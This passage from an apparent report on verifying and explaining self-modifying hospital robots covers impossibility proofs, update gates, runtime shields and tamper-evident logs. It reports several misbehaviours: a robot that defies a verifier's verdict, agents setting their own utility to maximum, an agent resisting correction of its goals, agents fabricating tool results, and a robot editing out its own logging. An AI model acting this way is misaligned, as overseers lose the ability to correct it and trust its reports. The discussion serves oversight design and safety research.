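This argument doesn't fit robots exactly, because they run indefinitely and have to respond to each input within a fixed time, even while running X. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, handle this with a robot that stands idle and runs X in the background, a few instructions per cycle. If X ever finishes, the robot starts breaking the rule. Anyone who could decide from the robot's program whether it will always obey could therefore decide whether X finishes.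 If an idle robot would already break the rule, such as a duty to deliver medicines, they instead use an obedient robot that stops for good if X finishes.

The proof assumes that the robot can run any computation, either itself or on an outside computer, and that programmers can combine any robot's program with an idle one. It also assumes that a violation still counts if the robot stood idle before it, and that forbidden idleness still counts if the robot was active first.

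Wiedermann and van Leeuwen also consider a verifier that reads the program and can then test the robot for any finite length of time before giving a verdict. They give the robot access to the verdict. If the robot passes, it breaks the rule afterwards, and if it fails, it obeys forever, so the verdict is wrong either way. This argument holds even if the robot can't run every possible computation, and even if the verifier isn't an algorithm.

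In *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*, van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021) consider a module that judges interactions between robots as they happen. They assume that a robot can read the program and state of the robot it is dealing with, that programmers can freely combine parts of programs, that a robot can run the judging module itself, and that in some situations the robot has both an acceptable and an unacceptable message to choose from. A contrary robot runs the module on the message it is going to send. No deterministic module can judge this robot correctly, because the robot sends the unacceptable message if the module outputs "acceptable" and the acceptable one if it outputs "unacceptable".

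### What the proofs leave open

None of these arguments depends on self-modification. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann state in their 2021 paper that they don't assume robots learn, and a robot with a fixed program can be contrary. The limits are therefore not evidence that guarantees are harder in principle for Alaieri and Vellino's self-modifying robots than for robots with fixed programs. A robot that learns by a fixed updating rule is still a single program whose stored numbers change.

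The results rule out any single method that works for every program, but an engineer may still prove what a particular program will do. For example, if neither of the delivery robot's corridors leads into the isolation ward and the robot follows its route correctly, it will never enter the ward, whatever its estimates are.

An engineer can also prove something about the estimates themselves. Suppose both starting estimates and all trip times are between 30 and 300 seconds. The halfway updating rule always gives a number between the old estimate and the time taken, so the estimates will stay in that range after any number of trips in any order. This proof covers every version the robot could ever have, but it can't be used to predict which corridor the robot will take on Friday.

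Wiedermann and van Leeuwen go too far when they conclude that their results rule out "ethical governors", components that keep a running robot from acting unethically. The proofs rule out only a governor that always gives the correct yes-or-no answer for every robot. A governor could instead stop the robot whenever it can't determine the answer, though it may then block many harmless actions. The contrary robot in the proofs also has to act after it receives the verdict, which its program can't do if the governor sits between the program and the motors. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen sensibly recommend restricting the programs that robots may run and building robots to be correct from the start.

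### Thirty edits, a billion versions

Self-modification adds a practical problem because the number of possible versions doubles with each independent edit the robot can choose to make. With 30 such edits, there are 2^30 possible versions, or about 1.07 billion. An automatic check that takes one second per version would need 34 years to cover them all. Testing each version in 300 one-minute runs would take five hours per version, or about 612,000 years in total.

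A robot that makes each edit at most once, and never undoes one, will pass through no more than 31 of these versions, but nobody knows in advance which 31. Testing the edits separately isn't enough either, because they can interact. One edit might let the delivery robot use the service lift, and another might let it choose again at each junction. Each could be harmless alone, but together they could take the robot to the floor with the isolation ward.

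The hospital can avoid checking a billion versions by checking each change when the robot proposes it, or by enforcing the important rules somewhere the robot cannot edit.

### Demanding a proof for each change

The strictest check is a proof that the change will be an improvement. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* describes a theoretical machine that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful according to a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes. The proof relies on axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its initial code and the utility function. The machine can rewrite any part of its code, including the part that searches for proofs. Each rewrite is optimal given the axioms, because the machine must first prove that it would gain nothing by searching for an alternative.

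This guarantee is very strong, but a robot that required it might rarely change. After one slow trip, the delivery robot could not prove that corridor B is the better choice unless its axioms covered how often beds block corridor A. Without a proof, it would keep its initial method, however poor. According to *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), if no rewrite is provably useful, humans will not find one either. That may be true of rewrites with proofs, but engineers adopt most improvements on much weaker evidence. If the axioms describe the building wrongly, the robot can also prove that a harmful change is useful.

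Another difficulty arises when the new version will also rely on proofs. To approve it, the old version has to show that whatever the new version proves is true. If both use the same formal system, the old version has to show this about its own system. By Löb's theorem, a formal system of this kind can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements that it can already prove. The machine therefore cannot justify even an obviously safe rewrite in this way. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares argue that this problem, called the *Löbian obstacle*, affects Gödel machines.

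Simply adding an axiom of trust makes things worse. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent whose goal is for a button to be pressed eventually. The agent reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that somebody will press it later. Either way the button gets pressed, so it waits. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

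They discuss two partial solutions. One uses a ladder of formal systems, each of which can be used to prove the one below reliable. An agent that starts on the seventh rung can rewrite itself only seven times. The other uses an infinite sequence of systems and permits unlimited rewrites, but it works only for a restricted class of claims, such as those about what will happen up to a given time. They could not extend their proof to Gödel machines.

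The obstacle is less serious for a hospital robot than for a machine that must approve its own successors' reasoning, because engineers can keep the proof checker outside the robot and vouch for it themselves. To prove that a new route planner stays out of the isolation ward, they need facts about the planner and the building, but the proof doesn't have to include a claim that the checker is reliable. The drawback is that the robot can never improve the checker.

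A proof that a change is useful also assumes that the robot keeps the same idea of what is useful. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three types of agent to determine which would preserve their goals if they were free to change them.

A *hedonistic* agent scores each possible future by the goals it will have at that time, so it does best by adopting a goal that gives every outcome the maximum score. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a chess program discovers a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its utility to 1 for every outcome, so it no longer needs to win.

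An *ignorant* agent evaluates the future using its present goals, but it predicts that no modification will change how it chooses. It is therefore indifferent between a harmless modification and a disastrous one, and may damage itself by accident.

A *realistic* agent also uses its present goals, but it predicts how its modified self would behave. It leaves its chess goal alone because a version content with any result would win fewer games. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal for its original goals, at least in the situations that actually arise.

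This theorem assumes that the agent knows what every modification would do and calculates perfectly, which no real robot does. Not every hospital would want such an agent, because if the designers got the goals wrong, a realistic agent would resist having them corrected. It might also switch off its own exploration, since random trials usually lower its expected score. Stable goals also don't make a robot's choices predictable, since it can keep the goal of fast delivery forever while changing its route every day.

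### Testing each change at a gate

An update gate relies on tests instead of proofs, as RoboFoundry does when it keeps an edit that fixes a failed task. Nguyen and colleagues call the set of changes that a robot in state s may make its *admissible region*, C(s). They put the checks that take the least effort first. A limit on the size of each step rejects drastic changes. A simulator or learned world model then tests the new version. The next check rejects any loss on a protected set of safety-critical abilities, a requirement they call *monotonicity*. The final check compares the robot's goals with what its operators and users intend. Throughout, people can pause the process, return to an earlier version, or lock parts of the robot against change.

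The size of the change the gate permits can depend on how well the robot's world model predicts. In one example from Nguyen and colleagues, a humanoid gets a new gripper, but its world model learned from the old one. The gate should allow only small corrections to its grasp at first, and larger ones as the predictions improve. The world model is the weak point, because as joints wear and sensors drift, the simulated robot becomes less like the real one, and the gate may pass a change that fails on the ward. Nguyen and colleagues also know of no humanoid system that explicitly enforces monotonicity.

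The best figures on what a gate contributes come from simulated credit screening rather than a robot. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) simulated a system that flags suspicious cases. When the legal rules changed, the system began to flag too many, and a search procedure proposed edits to repair it. The gate tested each edit on past cases relabelled under the new rules. To pass, an edit had to reduce the targeted kind of error by a statistically clear margin and get wrong no more than 0.5% of the cases that the current version got right.

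Over 90 runs, the gate admitted 144 of 7,449 proposed changes, and none of the 144 increased errors on past cases that Akhtyamov had kept back. He then replaced the gate with a simpler test that accepted any change that reduced visible errors in recent cases. With this test, the system admitted 550 changes, 309 of them harmful. In 49 of the 90 runs, it ended up missing more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged.

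The simpler test failed because reviewers looked at every flagged case but only 5% of the cleared ones, so a change that flagged fewer cases appeared to make fewer mistakes. One proposal, which would have removed 287 false alarms, passed the gate's test for improvement. The gate still rejected it because it would also have introduced errors in 864 of the 6,696 cases that the system had been getting right. A delivery robot could go wrong in the same way if staff reported every late delivery but few near-collisions.

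The gate also blocked good changes. Under the most severe rule change, the correct repair altered so many cases that random errors alone could push it over the 0.5% limit. The gate rejected the correct repair 24 times, and the system recovered in only five of ten runs. With a limit of 1%, the system recovered in all ten. When Akhtyamov left the old labels on the past cases, the gate rejected all 8,490 proposals, 470 of which were the correct repair. A gate can therefore keep a system following outdated rules unless people update its tests.

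Akhtyamov acknowledges that the 144 harmless changes are weaker evidence than they seem. The held-out cases came from the same history as the gate's test cases, so a change that passed one set would almost always pass the other. The simulation contained no language model, and he gave the search procedure a library that already included the right repair. The contrast with the 309 harmful changes is more informative.

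This kind of test is also harder for robots. A credit case contains the facts needed to decide it again under a new version. The delivery robot's log records how long corridor A took on Tuesday morning, but not how long B would have taken, so a robot's gate needs new trials or a simulator to supply the missing information. If it relies on trials, some useless changes will pass by luck. If each useless change has a 2.5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 30 passes is about 53%, assuming the tests are independent.

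A gate that limits the harm from each change can still let small harms add up. Suppose the delivery robot keeps 50 cm away from people, and its gate accepts any change that saves time and reduces this distance by no more than 1 cm. After 30 accepted changes, the robot could be passing people at 20 cm. Akhtyamov's gate has the same weakness, because it compares each candidate only with the version it would replace. If each change spoiled 0.5% of the originally correct cases that were still correct, only about 61% of the originally correct cases would remain correct after 100 changes. His gated system never admitted more than four changes in a run, so the results don't show how it would behave after many more.

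The remedy is to compare every candidate with a fixed standard as well as with its predecessor. If the gate also required at least 45 cm, it would stop the drift after five changes. Monotonicity on protected abilities would achieve this, but only for abilities that somebody thought to measure. Safety declined just as gradually in the self-training models that Shao and colleagues studied, and a gate that tested only task performance would not have detected the decline.

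### Keeping the rules out of the robot's reach

The hospital can also enforce the 45 cm rule while the robot is moving. A *runtime shield*, a component between the decision procedure and the motors, checks each command and replaces a forbidden one with a safe action, such as stopping. The robot may change any part of itself except the shield, so engineers need to verify the shield only once for the result to hold for all 1.07 billion versions.

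This approach comes close to providing the predictable rules that Alaieri and Vellino want, while still letting the robot learn. Winfield's consequence engine is an early example of a similar approach.

The guarantee holds only if the shield can measure what the rule is about. A shield with a reliable distance sensor can enforce "stay 45 cm away from people", but it cannot enforce "act ethically". The shield should also have its own sensors or a perception system that the robot cannot modify. Otherwise, the robot may learn to classify a person in a wheelchair as a trolley, and the rule will no longer protect that person.

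A safe action must also be available at every moment. Nguyen and colleagues describe a method for a robot working inside a cabinet, where keeping one part of its body from colliding may make another part hit something. When the limits conflict, the method relaxes them and keeps the violations as small as possible. This is reasonable engineering, but it no longer guarantees that the robot will stay within its limits. They also describe shields that learn their safety limits from new data. These shields can adapt to changes in the robot's body, but verifying them once is no longer enough.

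Rules translated from ordinary language are even less reliable. The same survey describes ShieldAgent, a guard for software agents that converts written policies into rules a program can check. It detected only 90.1% of violations.

Engineers can instead train a robot to respect a limit, so that it needs no separate shield. Nguyen and colleagues report that a Unitree G1 humanoid trained this way climbed stairs and avoided obstacles. But the limit is then part of the robot's policy, which later learning could change.

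A fixed rule can also be wrong for the situation, and the robot cannot learn to override it. In Winfield's example with the hole, the robot saves a person by bumping into her. A shield that prohibited all contact with people would prevent this, and she would fall. A shield also does not ensure that the robot does its job. A delivery robot could stand in the pharmacy all day and deliver no medicines without breaking any rule about distances or wards.

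With a shield in place, the nurse can count on the robot to stay out of the isolation ward, but she still can't tell which corridor it will use. The hospital could make the route predictable too by permitting only corridor A, but then on some mornings the robot would have to wait behind a bed while corridor B was clear.

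## Finding what makes a choice hard to explain

A nurse who couldn't predict a delivery robot's route may still ask afterwards why it went that way. A good answer must describe accurately how the robot chose, in terms she can understand. *Opacity* is the lack of such an explanation. A printout of the robot's network weights would be accurate, but she couldn't understand it. She would understand "corridor B seemed quicker", but that may not be why the robot chose the route.

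Alaieri and Vellino connect the difficulty of explaining a robot's choices with self-modification. But a robot that has learned nothing since it left the factory can also make choices that are hard to explain, so it is worth finding out how much learning adds to the difficulty.

### Opacity before and after a change

*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of opacity in neural networks. *Training opacity* means that experts can't say how the training data led to the network's weights. *Inference opacity* means that they can't say why the network turns a given input into a given output. *Update opacity* means that they can't say why the present version of a network gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. For example, a doctor might enter identical symptoms before and after an update and get two different diagnoses.

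An engineer can look for update opacity by again comparing two frozen versions of the robot, this time the factory version and the present one. If she can't explain the factory version's choice, switching off the learning would not have removed that difficulty. Any further difficulty in explaining why the two choices differ comes from self-modification.

Hatherley classes update opacity as a subtype of inference opacity, but a robot can have either one alone. In the delivery robot example, the current estimates are 85 seconds for corridor A and 80 for B, so it is clear why the robot takes B. But if the old estimate of 60 seconds for A wasn't saved, nobody can explain why the robot took A yesterday. A robot run by a frozen vision-language-action model has inference opacity without update opacity, because its choices are hard to explain even though the model doesn't change. *Update Opacity*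 (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) allows for the delivery robot's case, since it includes missing logs and unsaved versions among the sources of update opacity.

### Weights that nobody can read

Suppose a vision-language-action model steers the delivery robot, and the robot turns towards corridor B. The version of the model that made this choice is a file of several billion numbers, and no single number represents corridor A or being in a hurry.

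The hospital can test whether the weights make the choice hard to explain by giving an engineer the frozen version, the exact inputs and a day to study them, then asking what the robot would have done if the door to corridor B had been shut. If she can find out only by running the robot, she has every number but no explanation. If the robot chose from a table of two estimates instead, she could answer in seconds.

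Alaieri and Vellino's main example of this problem is AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Se-dol by four games to one in March 2016. They write that even its developers had difficulty knowing why it made its errors and brilliant moves.

In the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, Chris Maddison, who contributed to AlphaGo, explains how the program chose its moves. A policy network, trained to mimic human experts, suggested which moves to explore. A value network then estimated the chance of winning from the positions they led to. (Alaieri and Vellino describe the two networks' roles the other way round.) The search could override the policy network's suggestions when it found a better move, and the program often played moves that went against conventional wisdom, such as move 37 in the second game.

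Some of AlphaGo's moves surprised its developers. In *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future*, Byford quotes Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, as saying that one aggressive move in the first game had left the team "pretty shocked". After the fifth game, Hassabis (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* that an early move had looked like a mistake but could have been a creative new one.

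The developers' accounts suggest that AlphaGo's networks stayed fixed throughout the match, though they don't state this outright. Hassabis told Byford that training the program and running tournaments between its versions took a lot of hardware, while playing took much less. After the match, Maddison said the team would spend the next few weeks studying the games to see how to improve the program. Aja Huang, another developer, reported in June that they had fixed the weakness behind the one defeat, so people made that improvement after the match. AlphaGo is good evidence that a learned system can be opaque, but it doesn't show that modifying itself during use is what makes it opaque.

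Some of the difficulty came from Go itself. Maddison said it is generally hard to decide which moves in a game are decisive, and a program with perfectly readable rules would not change that. The developers could still explain part of the defeat. AlphaGo had estimated a one in ten thousand chance that Lee would play move 78, which most people regard as the turning point.

McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used simple statistical models to detect many human chess concepts in the internal activity of AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program. But knowing which concepts a network represents isn't enough to explain why it chose a particular move.

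### Reasoning that is too long to follow

A robot's reasoning can be readable line by line but too long for anyone to use. A nurse could understand any one of a delivery robot's simulated actions, but at the pace of Winfield's consequence engine, about 60 a second, the robot would simulate 4,800 on an 80-second trip.

To test whether a record's length makes a choice hard to explain, an evaluator can give a reader the complete record for five minutes, then for a day, and ask each time what would have changed the robot's choice. If the reader answers better with more time, length is the obstacle. Ferrario and Hatherley similarly note that clinicians may have access to a system's update documents but no realistic chance to read them during acute care. They also warn that telling users about every change would overload them.

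Alaieri and Vellino imagine a moral dilemma in which a robot computes further ahead than a person can, which makes its choice hard to explain. This difficulty would arise even if engineers had written every rule by hand and the robot never learned.

### An account that names the wrong cause

Suppose the nurse asks the robot why it took corridor B, and it replies, "Corridor A was busy." The route planner had in fact compared two numbers, 85 and 80. A separate language model, which had no access to either number, wrote the plausible reply from the question and a map of the building.

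An engineer can test whether a robot's explanation depends on the real cause of its choice by changing the cause while keeping the route the same. In one run, the robot takes route B because its estimate for route A is high. In another, it takes B because staff have closed A for cleaning. If it gives the nurse the same explanation both times, the explanation doesn't depend on what determined the choice. A robot that passes this test may still give a false explanation, and self-reports from language models need much closer testing.

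Hatherley considers the objection that people also change their minds without telling their colleagues, so it may be unfair to demand more of a machine. He replies that human experts, unlike these systems, can answer questions about why their advice has changed. A robot with a language model can also answer such questions, so his reply now depends on how good its answers are.

Chen and colleagues call the resulting problem *misattribution*. Asked why it acted, an agent gives a fluent answer that leaves out the stored memory, retrieved document, tool result or permission that shaped the action. People then repair the wrong part. They may retrain a model when they should have isolated a bad memory, or blame a user's instruction when the decisive input came from a tool. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which poisoned entries in a shared memory looked like misalignment, a fault in the model's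 aims.

A hospital could make the same mistake. Suppose the robot waits outside ward 6 every morning because of an old note that the ward refuses deliveries before ten. If it tells staff that it is being careful around patients, they may ask the manufacturer to make it less cautious. That would leave the note in place, and the robot might move too fast near people. Chen and colleagues accept that the explanation given to a user can be a summary, as long as the internal record has enough detail for a repair.

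Agents can also report things that never happened. Shao and colleagues gave agents a deliberately broken tool, which made the task impossible. GPT-4.1 made up a result in 60% of cases without stored memories and 70% with them, and the rate for a Qwen model rose from 63.3% to 73.3%. These percentages would fit a test of only 30 tasks, in which case each rise amounts to three tasks and could easily be chance. The high rates without memories are more worrying. If a robot says it checked corridor A, somebody should look for the sensor reading.

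### What learning on the job adds

Self-modification can destroy the evidence of why a robot made an earlier choice. Suppose the delivery robot takes corridor B because it estimates 80 seconds for B and 85 for A. The trip takes 100 seconds, so the robot raises its estimate for B to 90. An engineer who then inspects the robot to find out why it took B will find a lower estimate for A, because the robot has overwritten the estimate that led it to choose B.

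She can detect this cause by asking for the version that was in use during the trip and seeing whether anybody can produce it. Running the present version on the old inputs is a poor substitute. If it chooses differently, she learns only that something has changed, and if it makes the same choice, its reason may be different.

A complete copy of the old version may not show which events produced it. One trip of 110 seconds raised the estimate for A to 85, but a trip of 90 seconds followed by one of 95 would have raised it by the same amount. The single slow trip suggests that a bed was in the way, while the pair suggests that the corridor has become slower, and the hospital would respond differently to each. One can test whether a robot has kept enough of its experience by picking a change and trying to work out which events led to it. If two different histories fit the records that remain,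 the robot has not kept enough. Nguyen and colleagues report that most existing robots discard much of their experience.

Summaries can lose the same information. In an example from Chen and colleagues, several notes record that a user wants short answers on one project. A summary that leaves out the project makes this look like a general preference, and readers can't tell what the original request covered.

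A gap in the record can also lead the robot to learn the wrong lesson. In *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026), a language model reviewed its attempts at spreadsheet tasks and wrote rules for next time. When the researchers damaged the records of those attempts, the model blamed garbled or cut-off output in 94 of 150 reviews, compared with 11 of 150 when the records were intact. It then wrote rules about distrusting logs and tools, which did not improve its work on later tasks. A robot that learned this way would build a false explanation into its next version.

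A choice may also depend on several changes together. Suppose the delivery robot has one note about beds in corridor A and another about morning floor-cleaning there, and either would be enough to send it down B. An engineer who deletes only one note, then restores it and deletes only the other, will see no difference either time. She has to delete both to find out that they matter. To test for interaction, engineers therefore need to remove changes one at a time and then in combination.

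Scores for individual memories don't solve this. *Spatial Memory Agent* (2026) rates each stored memory by how well tasks go when the agent retrieves it. But several memories may contribute to one result, and the paper acknowledges that the rating doesn't show what each one caused. Nguyen and colleagues note that changes can also spread between parts of a robot, since a new skill may require a change in the policy that controls its movements.

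When removing a memory does change the action, the engineer still has to check that the change makes sense, because a memory can alter what a robot does without leading it to the action the memory supports. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, studied a robot that had to return a block to its original tray. They gave a frozen policy pairs of histories that ended in the same present scene but called for different actions, and used the same random numbers for both. The action changed in every pair, but only 20 of the 64 pairs were fully reliable. In tests on a physical robot, the robot put the block in the wrong place in five of nine completed attempts.

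### Changes that a person can read

Self-modification can also make a robot easier to explain. Imagine two delivery robots in a hospital that run the same frozen vision-language-action model. One has added a line to its instructions: "Before ten, use corridor B, because beds block A." When that robot takes B at nine, an engineer can delete the line and run the same situation again. If the robot now takes A, the engineer can tell a nurse that it chose B because of an instruction to avoid beds in A, and she can walk to corridor A to check for them. The other robot might also take B at nine because of something in its weights, but nobody could point to the part responsible.

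Whether a person can read a robot's rule doesn't depend on whether the robot learned it. RoboFoundry's edits, for example, are learned but written in ordinary sentences. Alaieri and Vellino expect clear explanations from rule-based robots and poor ones from robots that learn, because the learning systems they have in mind are neural networks.

Nguyen and colleagues find that robots increasingly change through small, reversible modules and leave their main weights unchanged. An engineer can remove such a module to see which choices change, but if the module is itself a neural network, she still can't read it.

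A readable note may also be a poor guide to what the robot did with it. According to *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026), software agents sometimes do better when researchers alter or remove the summaries of their experience. The researchers classified tasks on which an agent succeeded without the summaries and failed with them. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on map websites, half of these failures came from jumping to conclusions, such as skipping a check because a summary led the agent to expect something to be there. The summary largely explains a failure like that. For Qwen3-32B, 62% to 79% of the failures, depending on the type of website, were classified as distraction. Knowing that a summary distracted an agent explains little about the action it took instead.

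Readable edits are still a clear improvement on retraining the weights while the robot is working, at least when there are few enough edits to read. After a thousand notes, their total length again makes the robot's choices hard to explain. The table lists what would help with each cause of difficulty.

| Cause of opacity | Can a robot that never learns at work have it? | Record or method that addresses it |
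|---|---|---|
| The weights have no readable meaning | Yes | Controlled changes to the network's inputs and internal activity |
| The reasoning is too long | Yes | A short answer to one specific question, with the full record available behind it |
| The spoken account comes from another process | Yes | A log of the estimates, notes and tool results that the robot used, to compare with its account |
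| The robot has overwritten the version that chose | No | A stored copy of every version, with the times when it was in use |
| Nobody kept the experience behind a change | Only for its original training | A record of the events that led to each change |
| Several changes interact | No | Repeated runs with changes removed singly and in combination |

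## Recording what an explanation will need

Once the delivery robot has overwritten an estimate, nobody can recover it by inspecting the robot. An engineer who has to explain last month's trip therefore depends on what the designers chose to record in advance.

### A record for each choice

Suppose a nurse asks in June why the robot took corridor B one morning in May. To answer, an engineer needs to know which version was running, what inputs it received, which candidate actions it generated, what it estimated for each, and how it selected one. She also needs to know the state of any random number generator and when messages arrived, since either can change the choice of an otherwise identical robot. The table shows what the robot could store for one trip and for the modification that followed it.

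| Record | Item | Delivery robot's entry (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Version | 57 |
| Choice | Inputs | Pharmacy to ward 6, both corridor doors open |
| Choice | Candidates | Corridor A, corridor B |
| Choice | Estimates | A 85 s, B 80 s |
| Choice | Selection | B, by the rule "take the lower estimate" |
| Choice | Random numbers | State of the generator before the choice; no random trial |
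| Choice | Timing | Last door reading 40 milliseconds before the choice |
| Modification | What changed | Estimate for B, from 80 to 90 s |
| Modification | Experience behind it | This trip, which took 100 s |
| Modification | Test passed | New estimate is between 30 and 300 s |
| Modification | Parent version | 57 (the new version is 58) |

Designers are most likely to leave out the rejected candidate, because it never led to movement. But without the 85-second estimate for corridor A, the engineer can't tell the nurse why the robot didn't go that way. The record should also include candidates ruled out before the robot made any estimates, such as a service lift that was out of order.

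A vision-language-action model may produce a movement without listing candidates or estimates. In that case, the robot can record only the exact images and instruction, the movement, and any random numbers the model used. An engineer has to work out the alternatives later by running the stored version of the model.

If the robot consults a language model on a server, it should save the whole request and reply. The model's name isn't enough, because the provider may withdraw the model, and even the same model can reply differently to the same request.

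### A record for each modification

Recording each version's parent lets an engineer trace version 58 back to the factory version, one modification at a time. The parent is part of a version's *provenance*, the record of where each part of the decision procedure came from. In a fleet, the record also has to identify the robot whose experience led to each modification. It should show whether the robot, the manufacturer or a member of staff made the modification, and the updating mechanism's settings at the time.

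A line about each rejected proposal is also worth keeping. Akhtyamov's update gate, for example, turned down some correct repairs. If staff ask why the robot still hasn't learned to use the lift, the answer may be that it proposed this change in March and the change failed a test.

### A flight recorder for robots

Winfield and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposed in 2017 that every robot should carry an *ethical black box*, the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously record sensor readings and relevant parts of the robot's internal state, so that investigators could find out how and why the robot caused an accident. Like Alaieri and Vellino, they connected this with trust, arguing that people were unlikely to trust robots without it.

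In 2022, Winfield, Jirotka and two colleagues published a draft open standard for such a recorder in social robots, the kind that interact with people. The recorder, which can be a device or a software module, securely stores sensor and motor data and the robot's control decisions to support investigations of accidents and near misses. Answering a nurse's question about an ordinary trip takes much the same data, but a recorder that keeps only the last few hours would not help her in June. A self-modifying robot also has to store its versions, so copying the flight recorder is not enough, because an aircraft doesn't rewrite its flight controls as it flies.

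IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, covers the transparency of autonomous systems more generally. It distinguishes five groups with different needs: users, the public, certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For each group it defines levels of transparency that an assessor can test. At one level for users, a person can ask the robot for a brief explanation of what it has just done, and at the next level, the person can ask what it would do in a given situation. The standard doesn't specify which level a hospital robot must reach, so somebody else has to decide that.

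### Making the log the robot's memory

A robot usually keeps its log separately from the state it acts on, so the two can differ. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a program that prevents this mismatch in software agents by making the log the only permanent record of the agent's state. ActiveGraph computes its current state by replaying the log from the beginning. It can add events to the log but never edit or delete them.

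Under this design, the delivery robot's log would contain its starting estimate of 60 seconds and a trip of 110 seconds. The robot would calculate the updated estimate of 85 seconds from these entries whenever it needed it, so it would never overwrite the original 60.

The system logs each event with an identifier, its type, its content, the time, the part of the system that produced it and a pointer to the event that triggered it, if there was one. When the agent consults a language model, the program stores the reply under a *hash* of the full request, a short fingerprint that changes if the request changes at all. A later run can then look up the reply without consulting the model again. In a demonstration that researched three companies, the system logged 671 events, including 103 calls to a language model and 48 to other tools. The model replies came from saved files, not a live model.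 Each claim in the resulting reports could be traced to its source document and the request that produced it.

The log also contains the agent's rules, so it records each self-modification as an event with an author, time and trigger. The delivery robot needs this kind of record. But Nakajima did not build or test a self-improving agent, and presents this use only as something the design would allow.

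A robot would also place demands on the design that company research doesn't. A choice between corridors depends on both estimates, so one pointer to a triggering event isn't enough, and the robot's log should list everything the choice used. The program saves no checkpoints, so it must go through every event from the start, even if there are a million. At the pace of Winfield's consequence engine, a robot that logged every simulated action would reach a million events in under five hours. Nakajima leaves open how to order events when several programs write at the same time, as they do in most robots. For neural networks, storing the new weights as well as the training data would be safer, because rounding differences could make a repeated training run produce slightly different weights.

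### How much to keep

Suppose the delivery robot records 100 kB of data a second, about as much as a modest compressed video stream. It would produce 8.6 GB a day (100 kB × 86,400 seconds) and about 3.2 TB a year. A year's log from one robot would fit on an ordinary disk, but a fleet of 50 would produce about 160 TB a year.

Almost all of this is sensor data. If each choice record takes 2 kB and the robot makes 100 deliveries a day, a year of choice records takes 73 MB. Deleting records this small would save little money, and the same is true of modification records when the modification is a changed number or a line of text.

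Saving network weights can take a lot of storage. A model with seven billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes 14 GB. If the robot made 100 deliveries a day, retrained the model after each one and saved a full copy every time, it would need 1.4 TB a day. A robot that keeps its main network fixed and learns through small added modules can save the network once and then only the modules. This is a practical argument for the modular designs that Nguyen and colleagues describe.

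The hospital can save the most storage by cutting raw sensor data. For example, the robot could keep everything for a week, which takes about 60 GB, and then keep full data only for trips with an accident, a near miss or a complaint, plus a random sample of ordinary trips. Without that sample, if the hospital found a bed in corridor A at every collision, it could not tell whether beds cause collisions or are always there.

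Compression can also make a record useless for rerunning an old version, because a network may respond differently to a compressed image than to the original. The robot should therefore save the exact image that its network received when it made the choice. An uncompressed colour image of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 150 kB, so saving one for each of 100 deliveries a day adds only 15 MB daily.

The one-week rule also needs an exception for data that the robot has learned from. One slow trip can keep the delivery robot out of corridor A for months, long after the hospital has deleted the video of the bed. Since this robot learns from every trip, the exception would cover all its data if the hospital applied it in full. A reasonable compromise is to permanently keep the duration of every trip and a few still images from any trip that changes which corridor the robot prefers.

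### Patients and staff in the log

A hospital robot's cameras record patients in their beds, and its delivery times can reveal who receives which medicine. The log also shows where staff were and how quickly they worked. European data protection law requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. These requirements are hard to reconcile with a log that nobody may edit.

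The robot could store "person, 1.2 m ahead" and discard the image. This protects the patient's privacy and is enough to explain why the robot stopped, if it detected her correctly. If it mistook a trolley for a person, the stored description repeats the mistake and an investigator can't discover it. The hospital could keep the images briefly, with stricter access, and keep the descriptions for longer.

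The hospital can delete personal data without altering an append-only log if the data is stored elsewhere. The robot encrypts each image with its own key and puts only a hash of the encrypted file in the log. When the hospital destroys the key, nobody can view the image, but the log remains intact and still shows that an image existed. What the robot learned from the image is harder to remove. The hospital can delete a note about a patient, but the effect on a network's weights may be spread over millions of numbers.

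### Protecting the log from the robot

A robot that is allowed to rewrite its planning code might also damage its log, even without any intent to deceive. If logging takes 50 milliseconds per choice and an update gate favors faster deliveries, an edit that removes the logging could pass. The robot should therefore be unable to modify the logger, just as it can't modify the runtime shield. It should be able to send entries to the logger but not change or delete them.

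Engineers can make tampering visible with a *hash chain*. Each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry *n* = H(entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

If someone changes entry 412, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate those hashes, so the logger should send its latest hash to a hospital server every few minutes. Anyone can then detect a change to any entry logged before the last hash the server received.

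The chain doesn't prevent the robot from writing a false entry. If the planner used 85 seconds but reported 80, the chain would preserve the 80. The logger should copy the messages that pass between the robot's parts, including the commands that reach the motors, rather than rely on the planner's summary. Numbered entries and a regular signal from the logger would reveal gaps. The hospital also has to decide what the robot should do when the logger fails. The robot could finish its current delivery and then wait, since an urgent medicine probably matters more than a complete record.

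Many robots learn from their own logs, as RoboFoundry does. They should work on a copy of the log, so they can summarise or reorganise it without affecting the original evidence.

### What European law requires

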